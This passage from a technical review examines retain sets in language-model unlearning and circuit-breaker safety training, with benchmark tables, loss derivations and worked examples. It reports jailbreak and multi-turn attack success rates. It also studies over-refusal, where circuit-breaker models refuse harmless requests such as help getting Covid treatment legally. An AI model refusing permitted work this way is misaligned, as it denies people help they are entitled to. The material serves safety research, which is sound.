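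Negative preference optimization retained slightly less with the SUITE data but forgot far more. Reverse questions still elicited 92% of the facts after training on the older-style data, and none after training on SUITE. SUITE adds reverse questions to the forget set as well as questions to the retain set, so this improvement probably comes mainly from the forget data.

RMU did not make the model forget the facts with either dataset. After unlearning with the older-style data, the model revealed only 4% of the facts when asked directly, but all of them when asked in reverse. The likely reason is that it had learned to react to one capitalised word, "Challenger", which reverse questions usually leave out. When Peleg and colleagues gave this model ten harmless questions containing the word, it answered all ten with gibberish, but it gave plausible answers when they wrote the word with a small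 c.

After training on SUITE, including its reverse questions, the RMU model still revealed 96% of the facts in reverse. Higher learning rates didn't help much. At the highest, the model still revealed 76% of the facts, and its MMLU score fell from 58.0 to 23.5, about the level of guessing. The search varied only the learning rate and the retain weight, so a different RMU layer or target might have worked better.

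### Which parts of the SUITE data helped

Peleg and colleagues also trained JensUn++ leaving out one kind of retain question at a time, adjusting the number of epochs so that every run saw the same number of examples. Average retention was 50.5 with all kinds included. It fell to 48.5 without same-form questions, 49.5 without shared-word questions and 50.0 without general knowledge.

Same-form questions therefore mattered most, which agrees with the results of Chang and Lee. Leaving them out lowered accuracy on same-form questions from 32% to 30%, a difference of only about 13 of the roughly 650 test questions. Accuracy on tiers 1 to 10 fell further, from 34.4% to 30.8%. As in the earlier experiment, the benefit extended to questions with a different form.

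Including shared-word questions in training showed no such benefit. Accuracy on them was 62% with them included and 68% without. Peleg and colleagues suggest that other retain questions already contained the important words, because any question about the shuttle in tier 0 can mention "Challenger". A developer may not need a separate set for each kind of neighbour if one set covers several features.

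The held-out tiers test whether protection extends to topics that never appear in training. For the next table, the same Llama model was trained on the SUITE training data to forget all four SUITE topics, one after another. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–10 | Tiers 11–15, never in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 44.0 | 42.5 | 57.2 |
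| Gradient difference | 17.3 | 37.2 | 47.0 |
| Negative preference optimization | 24.0 | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| JensUn++ | 38.7 | 40.1 | 54.6 |

Tier 0 lost the most, even though half of its questions were in the retain set. Beyond tier 0, distance gave little protection. Gradient difference lost 5.3 points on tiers 1 to 10 and 10.2 points on the more distant tiers, probably because training covered only the closer ones. With a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model, it lost 14.3 and 20.2 points. The other two methods lost about as much on the more distant tiers as on tiers 1 to 10, so with those methods, topics in the retain set had no clear advantage.

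### Scores on training questions

In the Challenger result, which came from the older-style data, negative preference optimization raised accuracy on the retain questions used in training to 76.5% but lowered it on unseen questions. The model therefore looks much better or much worse than the original depending on which questions the developer tests it on.

The higher score can't measure retention, because the model didn't know most of the answers until it learned them during unlearning. The retain loss was a next-token loss on 125 questions and their rewordings, repeated for ten epochs, and most answers were only a few words long. Memorising those answers lowers the loss without preserving anything else the model knows about space missions. Rewording the questions for the test doesn't solve the problem, since the answers stay the same.

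Choosing settings by accuracy on the retain questions used in training can select the most damaged model. When Peleg and colleagues raised the learning rate for negative preference optimization, accuracy on those questions rose from 76.5% to 85.7% and then 92.0%. Over the same three runs, MMLU fell from 56.7 to 34.7 and then 32.8, and the model's answers to ordinary requests became extremely repetitive.

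Methods that match the frozen model don't inflate the score in this way, because their target includes the original model's wrong answers. JensUn scored 26.9% on the training questions, close to the original 27.7%, and its accuracy on unseen questions from the same tiers stayed at 36.0%, but its accuracy on tier 0 fell from 44% to zero. Testing on unseen questions can therefore detect memorisation but still miss damage to a kind of neighbour that the test leaves out.

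General benchmarks can miss the same damage. After the Ministral model forgot all four SUITE topics with gradient difference, its MMLU score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.6, but its accuracy on tier 0 fell from 38.7% to 12.0%.

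## The retain set in circuit breakers

Circuit breakers target a kind of output rather than a body of knowledge. A model should explain what methamphetamine does to the body, but it shouldn't help someone make the drug. Both conversations share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so a developer can't separate the training data by topic. The circuit breaker set, which serves as the forget set, contains examples of harmful behaviour. The retain set needs ordinary conversation and harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones.

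The retain set needs to mark the line between harmful and harmless text because training affects more than the text it targets. Zou and colleagues sorted their harmful examples into six categories and trained a separate model on each. The model trained on general harmful content let through at most 4.2% of attacks in any category. The one trained only on chemical and biological harm let through 0.4% in its own category and between 12% and 41% in the others. If training on one kind of harmful text affects other kinds, it can also affect harmless text that resembles them.

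### The rerouting loss

On the circuit breaker set, representation rerouting (RR) minimises

L_forget = max(0, cos(h_θ(x), h_0(x))), where cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

h_θ(x) is the current hidden state and h_0(x) is the frozen model's. The loss is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Without the cut-off at zero, training would keep turning the hidden state past the right angle, towards the opposite of its original direction.

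For example, if the original hidden state is (3, 4), moving it to (4, −3) lowers the loss to zero. Doubling the original to (6, 8) leaves the loss at 1, because length has no effect on a cosine. The loss doesn't specify where the hidden state should end up, and a 4,096-dimensional hidden state has 4,095 independent directions at right angles to it. In Zou and colleagues' examples, the model starts a harmful answer and then drifts into meaningless text.

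The gradient of this loss with respect to the hidden state has length sin φ / ‖h_θ‖, where φ is the angle between the two states. It is therefore zero at the start, grows as the states separate, and drops abruptly to zero at a right angle. Since the retain gradient is also zero at the start, the first update would do nothing in exact arithmetic, so rounding errors presumably start the training.

Zou and colleagues also tried RMU's loss in place of the cosine loss. Training failed to converge on Llama-3-8B. On Mistral-7B it converged, and 2.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.0% for RR, but the MT-Bench conversation score was 7.1 instead of 7.5.

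For both models, Zou and colleagues computed the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and put low-rank adapters in every linear layer from 0 to 20. They chose adapters because training was more stable and the model kept more of its abilities than when they changed the weights directly. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, so the layer uses W + BA. Training changes only B and A. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which retrains circuit breakers for comparison with its own method, gives the adapters a rank of 16. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that means 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

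### What the 2024 retain set contained

To build the circuit breaker set, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They removed examples too similar to those in HarmBench, the benchmark they used to measure robustness. The retain set had up to three parts:

- **UltraChat**, a collection of instructional conversations, protects ordinary chat.
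- **XSTest** contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. These raise the retain loss if the model starts reacting to the word "kill" alone.
- **Refusals** pair harmful requests with replies that decline them. Only Llama-3 received these, because it already refused harmful requests and Mistral-7B had no such training.

The retain loss is the unsquared distance between the model's current hidden states and its original ones, and it keeps the two close on all three kinds of text. The retain set includes refusals because the developer wants the model to keep declining harmful requests.

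Refusals in the retain set can conflict with the circuit breaker set. A language model processes text from left to right, so its hidden states on a request don't depend on the answer that follows. If the retain set pairs a request for bomb-making instructions with a refusal, and the circuit breaker set pairs the same request with the instructions, the hidden states on the request are the same in both. Zou and colleagues apply the rerouting loss to the user's text as well as the assistant's, so the rerouting loss would push those states away from their original direction while the retain loss tried to keep them unchanged.

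The retain loss would probably outweigh the rerouting loss. Suppose the hidden state has a length of 10 and can move freely. Before weighting, the rerouting loss pushes it with a force of at most 1/10, while the retain loss pulls it back with a force of 1. Under the RR weight schedule, the pull exceeds the largest possible push from step 28 of 150 onwards. Rerouting would then have little lasting effect on the request.

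Zou and colleagues addressed this by deleting the harmful request from circuit breaker examples and keeping only the harmful answer. These examples share no requests with the refusal data. The deletion also avoids triggering Llama-3's own refusals. A harmful request normally leads the model towards refusing, whereas a harmful answer on its own produces hidden states more like those that follow a successful attack. The rerouting loss also covers user text, which suggests that some complete exchanges stayed in the set, so some of the conflict may remain.

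They tested both choices on Llama-3-8B. Attack success is the average percentage of attempts that produced harmful output, over six kinds of attack.

| Training data | Attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| No refusals in the retain set | 0.6 | 7.7 |
| No text that bypasses refusal in the circuit breaker set | 5.8 | 8.1 |

Removing the refusals from the retain set made the model more robust but worse at conversation. Without them, nothing in the set preserves the model's hidden states on harmful requests, so rerouting can begin before the model starts to answer, which would explain the extra robustness. The lower conversation score, from MT-Bench, suggests that rerouting also disrupted the model's handling of harmless requests, although that benchmark doesn't measure refusals directly.

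### The costs reported in 2024

Zou and colleagues claimed that circuit breakers barely reduce standard capabilities. On six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, Mistral-7B averaged 65.4 both before and after training, while Llama-3-8B's average fell from 68.8 to 68.3. Scores fell most on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a short passage. Mistral dropped from 84.8 to 82.6 and Llama-3 from 78.6 to 76.8.

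"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, on 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Because a rerouted model may produce gibberish instead of a refusal, the paper checks for both refusal phrases and unusually high perplexity. The refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and nearly tripled for Llama-3, from 2.2% to 6.2%, or 20 more refusals. The paper compares these rates with 20.6% for Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model from the same period.

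They also used WildChat to compare RR with a simpler use of the same data. They trained small classifiers to distinguish the circuit breaker set from the retain set using the model's hidden states, then stopped the model's answer whenever a classifier flagged it. With thresholds set so that Llama-3 refused 6.2% of WildChat requests under each method, 6.8% of attacks succeeded against the better classifier and 3.1% against RR. So RR's robustness doesn't come only from refusing more often. But the refusal rates were matched only on ordinary requests, few of which are near the line between harmless and harmful.

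### Harmless requests that sound harmful

*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 post from Confirm Labs, tested the released Llama-3 model on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), and found that refusals rose from 4% to 38.5% with circuit breakers. *OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2025) used the same benchmark to measure over-refusal in 32 language models.

In the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one of the testers argued that the model had shifted towards reacting to alarming words instead of judging the whole request. For example, it refused to help someone get Covid treatment "without breaking the law". It also refused to respond to someone who mentioned that their neighbour was a drug dealer who liked guns, whereas the original Llama-3 offered sympathy. A commenter replied that word matching couldn't be the whole explanation, since the model also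 recognised harmful requests that contained no such words or were translated into French.

The tester reproduced roughly the same WildChat figures as Zou and colleagues and, after reading the refused prompts, concluded that most of those refusals had little to do with harmful content. The WildChat and OR-Bench figures can therefore both be right, since WildChat measures how often ordinary users are refused and OR-Bench measures how well the model distinguishes harmless requests from harmful ones that look similar. Another commenter questioned whether refusing some of the more suspicious OR-Bench prompts was a flaw, which is fair for individual prompts but doesn't explain a ninefold increase.

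Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, found a similar problem with the released models. They also trained their own circuit breakers on different data, drawn from UltraChat and two safety datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. The table gives percentages, except for general capability, which is an average score on eight benchmarks. Attack success covers eight kinds of attack, and the next two columns show the share of harmless prompts each model answered.

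| Model | Attack success | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 34.0 | 85.1 | 92.0 | 67.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, released RR | 8.0 | 85.8 | 52.4 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, retrained RR | 8.6 | 84.4 | 89.2 | 66.6 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 60.6 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-7B, released RR | 11.7 | 86.2 | 82.0 | 58.9 |
| Mistral-7B, retrained RR | 19.2 | 86.9 | 97.6 | 59.0 |

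The released Llama-3 model answered as many XSTest questions as the original, but only about half of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Its retain set included XSTest but not WildJailbreak. A developer who measured over-refusal only on XSTest would have missed the refusals on WildJailbreak.

The retrained Llama-3 model answered nearly as many WildJailbreak prompts as the original and had almost the same average robustness as the released one. However, Yousefpour and colleagues had trained it partly on harmless WildJailbreak prompts, so its WildJailbreak score has the same weakness as the released model's XSTest score. The change in data also made the Mistral model clearly less robust than the released one, and it raised the success rate of attackers with access to the Llama-3 model's internals from 10.2% to 18.0%.

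The early claim that circuit breakers barely reduce performance has therefore held for general benchmarks but not for harmless requests that sound harmful, which the models refuse more often. The increase in over-refusal varies a lot between training runs, which makes later comparisons hard to interpret. *HARC* (2026) retrains circuit breakers on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with what it calls the original data mixture, but it lists only UltraChat and refusals as retain data, not XSTest, and takes its harmful examples from WildJailbreak. *BarrierSteer* computes the rerouting loss at layer 20 alone and uses batches of 8 instead of 16. Neither baseline matches the 2024 recipe, so their over-refusal rates may differ from those of the released models.

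### Adding borderline examples

Lu, Liu and colleagues rebuilt the retain set in *X-Boundary* (2025) to deal with over-refusal. They wanted to protect models against attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, whereas Zou and colleagues had concentrated on single-turn conversations. They first expanded the circuit breaker set with harmful answers that multi-turn attacks had drawn from another model. Then they made two changes to the retain set.

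They took up to 500 harmless but alarming prompts from OR-Bench's larger collection, removed overlaps with its test set, and had GPT-4o write helpful answers. These went into the retain set with UltraChat and the model's own refusals. They also added a separation loss:

L_sep = max(0, cos(h_θ(x_r), h_0(x_b)))

Here x_r is a harmful request with a refusal, and x_b is a borderline request with a helpful answer. The separation loss turns the hidden states on refusals away from the original hidden states on helpful borderline answers. Because the refusals are also in the retain set, the retain loss pulls their hidden states back at the same time. The weight of the separation loss falls on the same schedule as that of the rerouting loss, so it has the most influence early in training.

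The table shows how each step affected Llama-3-8B. Attack success is measured on one multi-turn benchmark, ActorAttack, and the other columns give the percentage of harmless prompts the model refused on each of four tests.

| Training | Attack success | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 13.7 |
| RR with single-turn harmful data | 36.5 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 14.3 | 26.0 |
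| Plus answers from multi-turn attacks | 16.5 | 23.6 | 27.7 | 36.0 | 52.0 |
| Plus borderline retain data | 15.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 11.7 | 35.3 |
| Plus separation loss | 16.5 | 8.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 28.7 |

Enlarging the circuit breaker set without changing the retain set roughly doubled over-refusal. Adding the borderline examples then reversed much of the increase without making this attack more successful. The model's scores on MMLU, school mathematics and coding stayed within about a point of their original values throughout, so those benchmarks did not reveal the over-refusal.

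The borderline data helped most on OR-Bench, which comes from the same source. This was even clearer on Qwen2.5-7B, where refusals fell from 34.0% to 6.3% on OR-Bench but only from 20.4% to 18.0% on XSTest, and rose from 26.0% to 28.3% on OKTest. Lu and colleagues suggest that the borderline examples, which a language model wrote, generalise poorly to the hand-written questions in XSTest and OKTest. The separation loss used the same examples but lowered refusals by about 8 points on XSTest and 12 on OKTest, so how a method uses borderline data can matter as much as having it.

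Lu and colleagues found that adding more borderline data reduced over-refusal but let more attacks succeed. In one experiment with 500 examples and no separation loss, training hardly improved robustness. They settled on 500 examples for Llama-3-8B, 200 for Mistral-7B, 100 for Qwen2.5-7B and 50 for Qwen2.5-14B. On Mistral, adding the borderline data raised the success rate of another multi-turn attack from 11.5% to 30.0%, and adding the separation loss lowered it to 13.5%.

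Their explanation is that hidden states for borderline requests lie among those for harmful requests, so rerouting disturbs both. Two-dimensional plots of the hidden states show this mixing, but reducing thousands of dimensions to two can make separate groups appear to overlap. The angles are better evidence. With borderline data in the retain set, the hidden states for these requests ended up closer to their original directions, and the separation loss brought them closer still.

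All four over-refusal tests use single prompts, so they can't show whether a model trained to resist multi-turn attacks also breaks off long, harmless conversations about sensitive subjects.

### Images, function calls and reasoning

Each time Zou and colleagues extended circuit breakers to a new kind of input, they added retain data of that kind. For a version of Mistral-7B that accepts images, they combined the text retain data with LLaVA-Instruct, a set of harmless conversations about images, and alternated between text and image examples during training. A language model wrote the harmful examples, which were requests and answers based on descriptions of ordinary photographs. With this training, the model's score went from 34.7 to 34.2 on a test of image understanding and from 79.2 to 79.3 on a test of conversation about images.

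For function calls, in which a model operates software by issuing structured commands, "Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" used examples from an existing dataset, Glaive, as extra retain data. A language model wrote the harmful examples, which were harmful requests for Glaive's own functions, such as one that sends email. Because the same functions appear in both sets, the model can't separate harmful from harmless examples by the function alone. After training, the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B carried out fell from 58% to 8%, while its score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of correct function use, rose from 74.8 to 76.0.

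These results suggest that matched retain data protects the new skill, but Zou and colleagues didn't train a version without it for comparison. The leaderboard also isn't designed to measure over-refusal, so a model could score well on it and still refuse to send a harmless email that mentions a lottery win.

Lu and colleagues tried circuit breakers on two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the Llama-based one, standard RR lowered the success rate of ActorAttack only from 83.5% to 77.5%. The model's score on AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, a difference of one problem. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 50.0% to 47.0%. Since RR hardly changed how the model responded to attacks, these small losses are weak evidence of what effective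 circuit breakers would do to reasoning.

X-Boundary worked much better on the same model, lowering ActorAttack's success rate to 34.0% while the AIME and GPQA scores stayed at 50.0%. The scores held even though the retain set that Lu and colleagues describe contains chat, borderline questions and refusals, but no long mathematical solutions. However, the model's average output on AIME fell from about 15,700 tokens to 13,300.

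## Why capabilities left out of the retain set degrade

The retain data for circuit breakers grew piece by piece, as researchers found harmless inputs that suffered and added examples of them. Knowledge unlearning has the same problem, for instance when virology and computer security scores dropped with Wikitext as the retain set. Ji and colleagues blame an "under-representative" retain loss, computed on a few documents that can't stand in for everything a model knows. The full argument has four steps:

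1. The forget loss changes parameters that the model also uses for other things.
2. The retain loss registers a parameter change only if the change alters the model's outputs or hidden states on retain text.
3. Some parameter changes have little or no effect on retain text.
4. If a capability is sensitive to those changes, the retain loss doesn't protect it.

Step 2 follows from the definition of the loss, while steps 1 and 3 are claims about real networks that experiments can test. The argument also holds only if the forget loss pushes the parameters in one of the unprotected directions, because a lack of protection does no harm by itself.

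### The retain loss close to the original model

Let θ_0 be the original parameters and δ the change that unlearning makes to them. Because a KL or squared-distance retain loss and its gradient both start at zero, the loss is approximately quadratic for small changes:

L_retain(θ_0 + δ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how steeply the loss curves upwards in each direction. In RMU, the right-hand side equals the average of ‖J(x)δ‖² over retain tokens, where J(x)δ is the first-order change that δ causes in a token's hidden state. If δ doesn't change the hidden state of any retain token, the right-hand side is zero, regardless of what δ does to other text.

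The other two retain losses respond differently to small changes from the original model. A next-token loss also has a linear term, and the unsquared distance in representation rerouting grows in proportion to a small change. But neither loss is affected by a change that doesn't alter how the model processes retain text.

The quadratic form is exact in a case that *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* uses, where a matrix U multiplies the output h of a layer's feed-forward block. The penalty for changing U by ΔU is the sum of ‖ΔU h‖² over the retain tokens. If ΔU acts only on directions in h that are never active on retain text, every term in the sum is zero.

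The practical problem is directions with very low curvature, where changes barely raise the retain loss. Directions where changes don't raise it at all are probably rare. A few hundred passages contain far more tokens than a typical hidden state has dimensions, so retain text usually activates every direction at least slightly.

A rough calculation shows what the retain weight can do about them. Along one direction, let g be the push from the forget loss and k the curvature of the retain loss. Let c be a constant that stands in for the limited length of training, since a short run can't move the parameters far. The parameters then change by

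−g / (c + λk)

With g = 1 and c = 0.01, the changes are:

| Curvature on retain text, k | Change with λ = 1 | Change with λ = 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.99 | −0.0008 |
| 0.0001 | −99 | −7.7 |
| 0 | −100 | −100 |

Increasing the retain weight has no effect in directions where the retain loss has zero curvature. A very large weight helps a lot in directions where the curvature is low, but it also freezes the directions that matter most for retain text, and the model may need to change some of those to forget.

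### A worked example

The calculation above treats the push from the forget loss as constant. In a method with a fixed target, such as RMU, protecting one direction can also make the others move further. A simplified model, a single linear layer with three weights, shows how.

The model multiplies each of an input's three numbers by a weight and adds the results. The weights start at (1, 1, 1). The forget input is (1, 1, 1), and its output must go from 3 to 0. Three harmless inputs, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each use one weight and start with an output of 1. The forget and retain losses are both squared errors.

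| Retain inputs | Change in the weights | Output on (1, 0, 0) | Output on (0, 1, 0) | Output on (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, −1.5, −1.5) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −3) | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Without a retain set, gradient descent changes all three weights equally, because the forget input uses them equally. Retaining (1, 0, 0) holds the first weight constant, so the other two must produce the whole reduction of 3. The output for the omitted input (0, 1, 0) then falls from 1 to −0.5, which is worse than the 0 it reached with no retain set. Retaining (0, 1, 0) as well moves the entire change to the third weight.

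Any positive retain weight gives the same result at convergence, because the forget and retain losses can both reach zero. The retain weight affects only the path training takes. If it is very small, training first reaches roughly (−1, −1, −1) and then slowly repairs the model's first weight. During the repair, the output on the omitted input (0, 1, 0) falls from 0 to −0.5, so performance on that input gets worse while the retain loss improves.

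The example exaggerates the effect because the forget input has no feature of its own. Suppose we add a fourth weight that starts at 0 and is used only by the forget input, which becomes (1, 1, 1, 3). With no retain set, the output on the second harmless input falls to 0.75. Retaining the first harmless input lowers it only slightly more, to about 0.73, because most of the change is made to the fourth weight.

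Evidence that using a retain set damages omitted knowledge more than using no retain set is hard to find. However, Chang and Lee's retain set of people in the same profession failed to protect knowledge about linked people. One would expect this result if the retain loss protected some knowledge and the extra training needed to forget damaged the rest.

### Does shared structure cause the damage?

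Step 1 implies that unlearning should do more harm when a model processes the forgotten material and other material in similar ways, which researchers call entanglement. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), an early test of this prediction, measured how mixed the forget and retain sets were in a model's internal representations before unlearning. Every algorithm tested did worse when the two sets were highly entangled.

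Image generators show a similar pattern. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) examines methods that stop a model from drawing one thing, such as a horse, and finds that they also worsen its drawings of related things, such as donkeys and zebras. One method scored 31.96 for "castle" (entanglement 0.27) and 1.81 for "dog" (entanglement 0.89), where a lower score means more collateral damage.

These comparisons vary the concept or the data, so something else about the highly entangled cases might explain the damage. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and the unlearning methods the same and varied the model. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and divided the articles into three groups:

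- **Forget:** biology, about 3.7% of the training tokens.
- **Adjacent:** medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.
- **Retain:** everything else.

To separate biology from the rest, they reserved a small subnetwork in every layer, made up of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward hidden units. Biology articles updated only this subnetwork. They switched it off for a random 10% of the non-biology articles, which trained the model to work without it. The other 90% of non-biology articles trained the whole model normally. The six models used this procedure for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training.

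Three measures of the distance between hidden states confirmed that biology became more separate as the percentage rose, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%. Wybitul and colleagues left the subnetwork in place and gave the unlearning methods no information about it.

The models were compared once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With RMU and with a version of gradient difference that concentrates on tokens the model predicts confidently, the retain loss rose about a quarter as much in the most disentangled models as in the most entangled one. With the third method, weight divergence regularization, the rise was smaller by a factor of only 1.3, and the standard errors overlapped. With RMU, the model with 20% separated training was an exception to the trend and did about as well as the most disentangled ones.

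The adjacent articles more closely resemble omitted capabilities, because no method trained on them during unlearning. The variant of gradient difference again did about four times as much damage in the most entangled model. Weight divergence regularization produced the same order, though the error ranges again overlapped. RMU showed no clear order, but it did so little damage overall that differences between the models may have been too small to detect.

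Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed properties of the models other than entanglement. One obvious candidate is where biology knowledge is stored, because the procedure concentrates it in a few parameters. This makes it harder to tell whether shared representations or shared parameters cause the damage, but step 1 requires only that one of them does. The models are also tiny by current standards, and biology is the only subject the study removed.

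Weight divergence regularization is also relevant to steps 3 and 4. Its objective uses no forget text, only lowering the next-token loss on the retain set while moving the parameters as far as possible from their original values. Biology still degraded because the retain set left it out. This shows that a capability can degrade without any loss aimed at it, although the method wasn't cleanly selective, since its retain losses were about a hundred times larger than RMU's.

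### Restricting the update to unused directions

If the damage comes from changing directions that harmless text activates, a developer could forbid those changes instead of penalizing them. Null-space projection does this by restricting updates to the null space of the retain data, which is the set of directions that the retain text doesn't activate.

*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) finds the main directions of the hidden states on retain text and splits any hidden state h into Ph, the part along those directions, and P⊥h, the part at right angles to them. The trained adapter responds only to P⊥h, so it leaves a retain hidden state unchanged if that state lies entirely along the main directions.

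"Disentangling Forgetting from Utility" applies a related method, called UUE, in several steps:

1. Insert a square matrix U after the feed-forward block in some of the middle layers, starting as the identity so that it changes nothing.
2. Run the retain text through the model and collect the vectors h that reach each matrix.
3. Compute the sum of hhᵀ over all retain tokens. Its eigenvectors are directions, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the retain text activates that direction.
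4. Keep only the directions whose eigenvalue is below a threshold γ.
5. Change U within those directions so that the outputs on forget text move towards the opposite of vectors that would make the original answers more likely.

The change in outputs, measured over all retain tokens together, is at most √γ times the size of the change to U, or a tenth of that size when γ = 0.01. The bound covers only one matrix and the retain text, not other text or the combined effect of changes in several layers.

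Varying the threshold tests the mechanism fairly directly, because a higher threshold lets training change directions that the retain text uses more. The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Phi model trained to forget 1% of the TOFU authors. Its last two columns measure word overlap with the correct answers.

| Threshold γ | General usefulness | Overlap on forgotten authors | Overlap on retained authors |
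|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.521 | 0.953 | 0.929 |
| 0.001 | 0.521 | 0.332 | 0.923 |
| 0.01 | 0.520 | 0.318 | 0.923 |
| 0.1 | 0.504 | 0.315 | 0.908 |

Raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.1 hardly improved forgetting but reduced both retention scores. The differences are small and come from one model on an easy task, but their direction is consistent with the argument.

Removing the projection from UUE substantially reduced general usefulness and retention, and also worsened the forgetting score. UUE uses retain data only to build the projection, so the version without it used no retain data. The comparison therefore shows that retain data matters, but not that projection works better than an ordinary retain loss.

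In the worked example, if the retain set contains all three harmless inputs, projection would allow no change to the weights because no direction is left for forgetting. An ordinary retain loss would instead produce a compromise that depends on λ. With λ = 1, each weight falls by 0.75 and the output on the forget input falls from 3 to 0.75.

This happens to some extent in real models. *KUDA* (2026) notes that strict projection makes it harder to thoroughly remove knowledge that shares representations with retained knowledge, so it uses a looser threshold. Sondej and colleagues also avoid shared directions, but they usually identify them using the forget set.

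In UUE's tests on hazardous knowledge, projection reduced the damage to other knowledge but didn't prevent it. With Wikitext as the retain set, UUE lowered Zephyr's average score on WMDP biology and cybersecurity from 54.5% to 35.4%. Zephyr's MMLU score, with a focus on subjects near the forgotten ones, also fell from 60.8% to 48.7%. RMU removed about as much hazardous knowledge but lowered the MMLU score further, to 42.4%. On Yi-34B, MMLU fell only from 72.6% to 71.0%, but the model also kept more of the hazardous biology, scoring 45.2%.

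Poor retain-set coverage could explain the Zephyr loss, since Wikitext contains little specialist biology or computer security. Some of the loss could also come from small errors that build up across the seven layers UUE changes.

### Retain data from one subject

In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a retain set covering one subject also preserves performance on another. They made a 7-billion-parameter Llama model forget physics, chemistry, biology and earth science, one after another, using ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school questions. In the main experiment, the retain set covered both language science and social science. In two further experiments, it covered only one of these subjects, and they tested retention on the other.

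Their score is the share of accuracy a model keeps on retained material minus the share it keeps on the forgotten subject, with both adjusted for guessing. A model that forgets everything it should and keeps everything else would score 1. The table shows the scores after forgetting the first subject. MRP, the method Wu and colleagues propose, removes directions from hidden states. It initially chooses directions at right angles to the hidden states on 200 retain examples.

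| Method | Both subjects retained | Language only, tested on social science | Social science only, tested on language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| RMU | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| MRP | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

RMU performed as well with one subject in the retain set as with two, and gradient difference performed no worse when it trained on social science. A narrow retain set can therefore sometimes protect a subject it doesn't contain. Negative preference optimization and MRP both performed worse, but their performance was far from collapsing.

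Because the score combines forgetting and retention, better forgetting could hide worse retention. Narrow retain sets look worse on accuracy alone. Most of the competing methods stayed within 5 points of the original accuracy when the retain set covered both subjects, but when it covered only one, most lost about 15 points on the omitted subject, while MRP lost less than 5 on social science.

Including a single subject therefore gave partial protection. The two subjects also share a format, since every question in the dataset is a school question with lettered options, and Wu and colleagues used the same instructions for all of them. Training on either subject would train the model to read a question, compare the options and answer with a letter, so the retain set may have covered much of what the test measures.

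### Retain data in one language

Languages provide another test, because text in two languages can express the same facts with almost no words in common. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They trained models on all the fictitious authors in one language, applied unlearning to 1% of the authors in one language, and tested the models in all five. In each run, the forget and retain examples were in the same language.

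Scores on retained authors changed very little, and Xiang and colleagues found no consistent pattern in them. This result seems to contradict the coverage argument, because most of the languages tested were missing from the retain set in each run.

Their main results show whether forgetting spreads between languages, and the table gives some of them for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The scores are for questions about the forgotten authors, and an automatic checker judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

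| Learned in | Unlearned in | Questioned in | Score before | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | English | 93 | −90 |
| English | English | German | 11 | −7 |
| English | German | English | 93 | −17 |
| German | English | German | 90 | −41 |
| German | Chinese | German | 90 | −3 |
| Turkish | English | Turkish | 99 | −55 |

Most changes across languages were small, but many of the scores were already low. The 7-point drop in the second row removed well over half of what the model could answer in German. The larger drops came in models that had learned the facts in German or Turkish and then unlearned them in English.

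The small changes on retained authors are also weaker evidence than they appear. Forgetting 1% of the TOFU authors does little general damage even in English, so little damage could spread to other languages. And a model that can answer only a tenth of the questions in a language has little accuracy to lose there.

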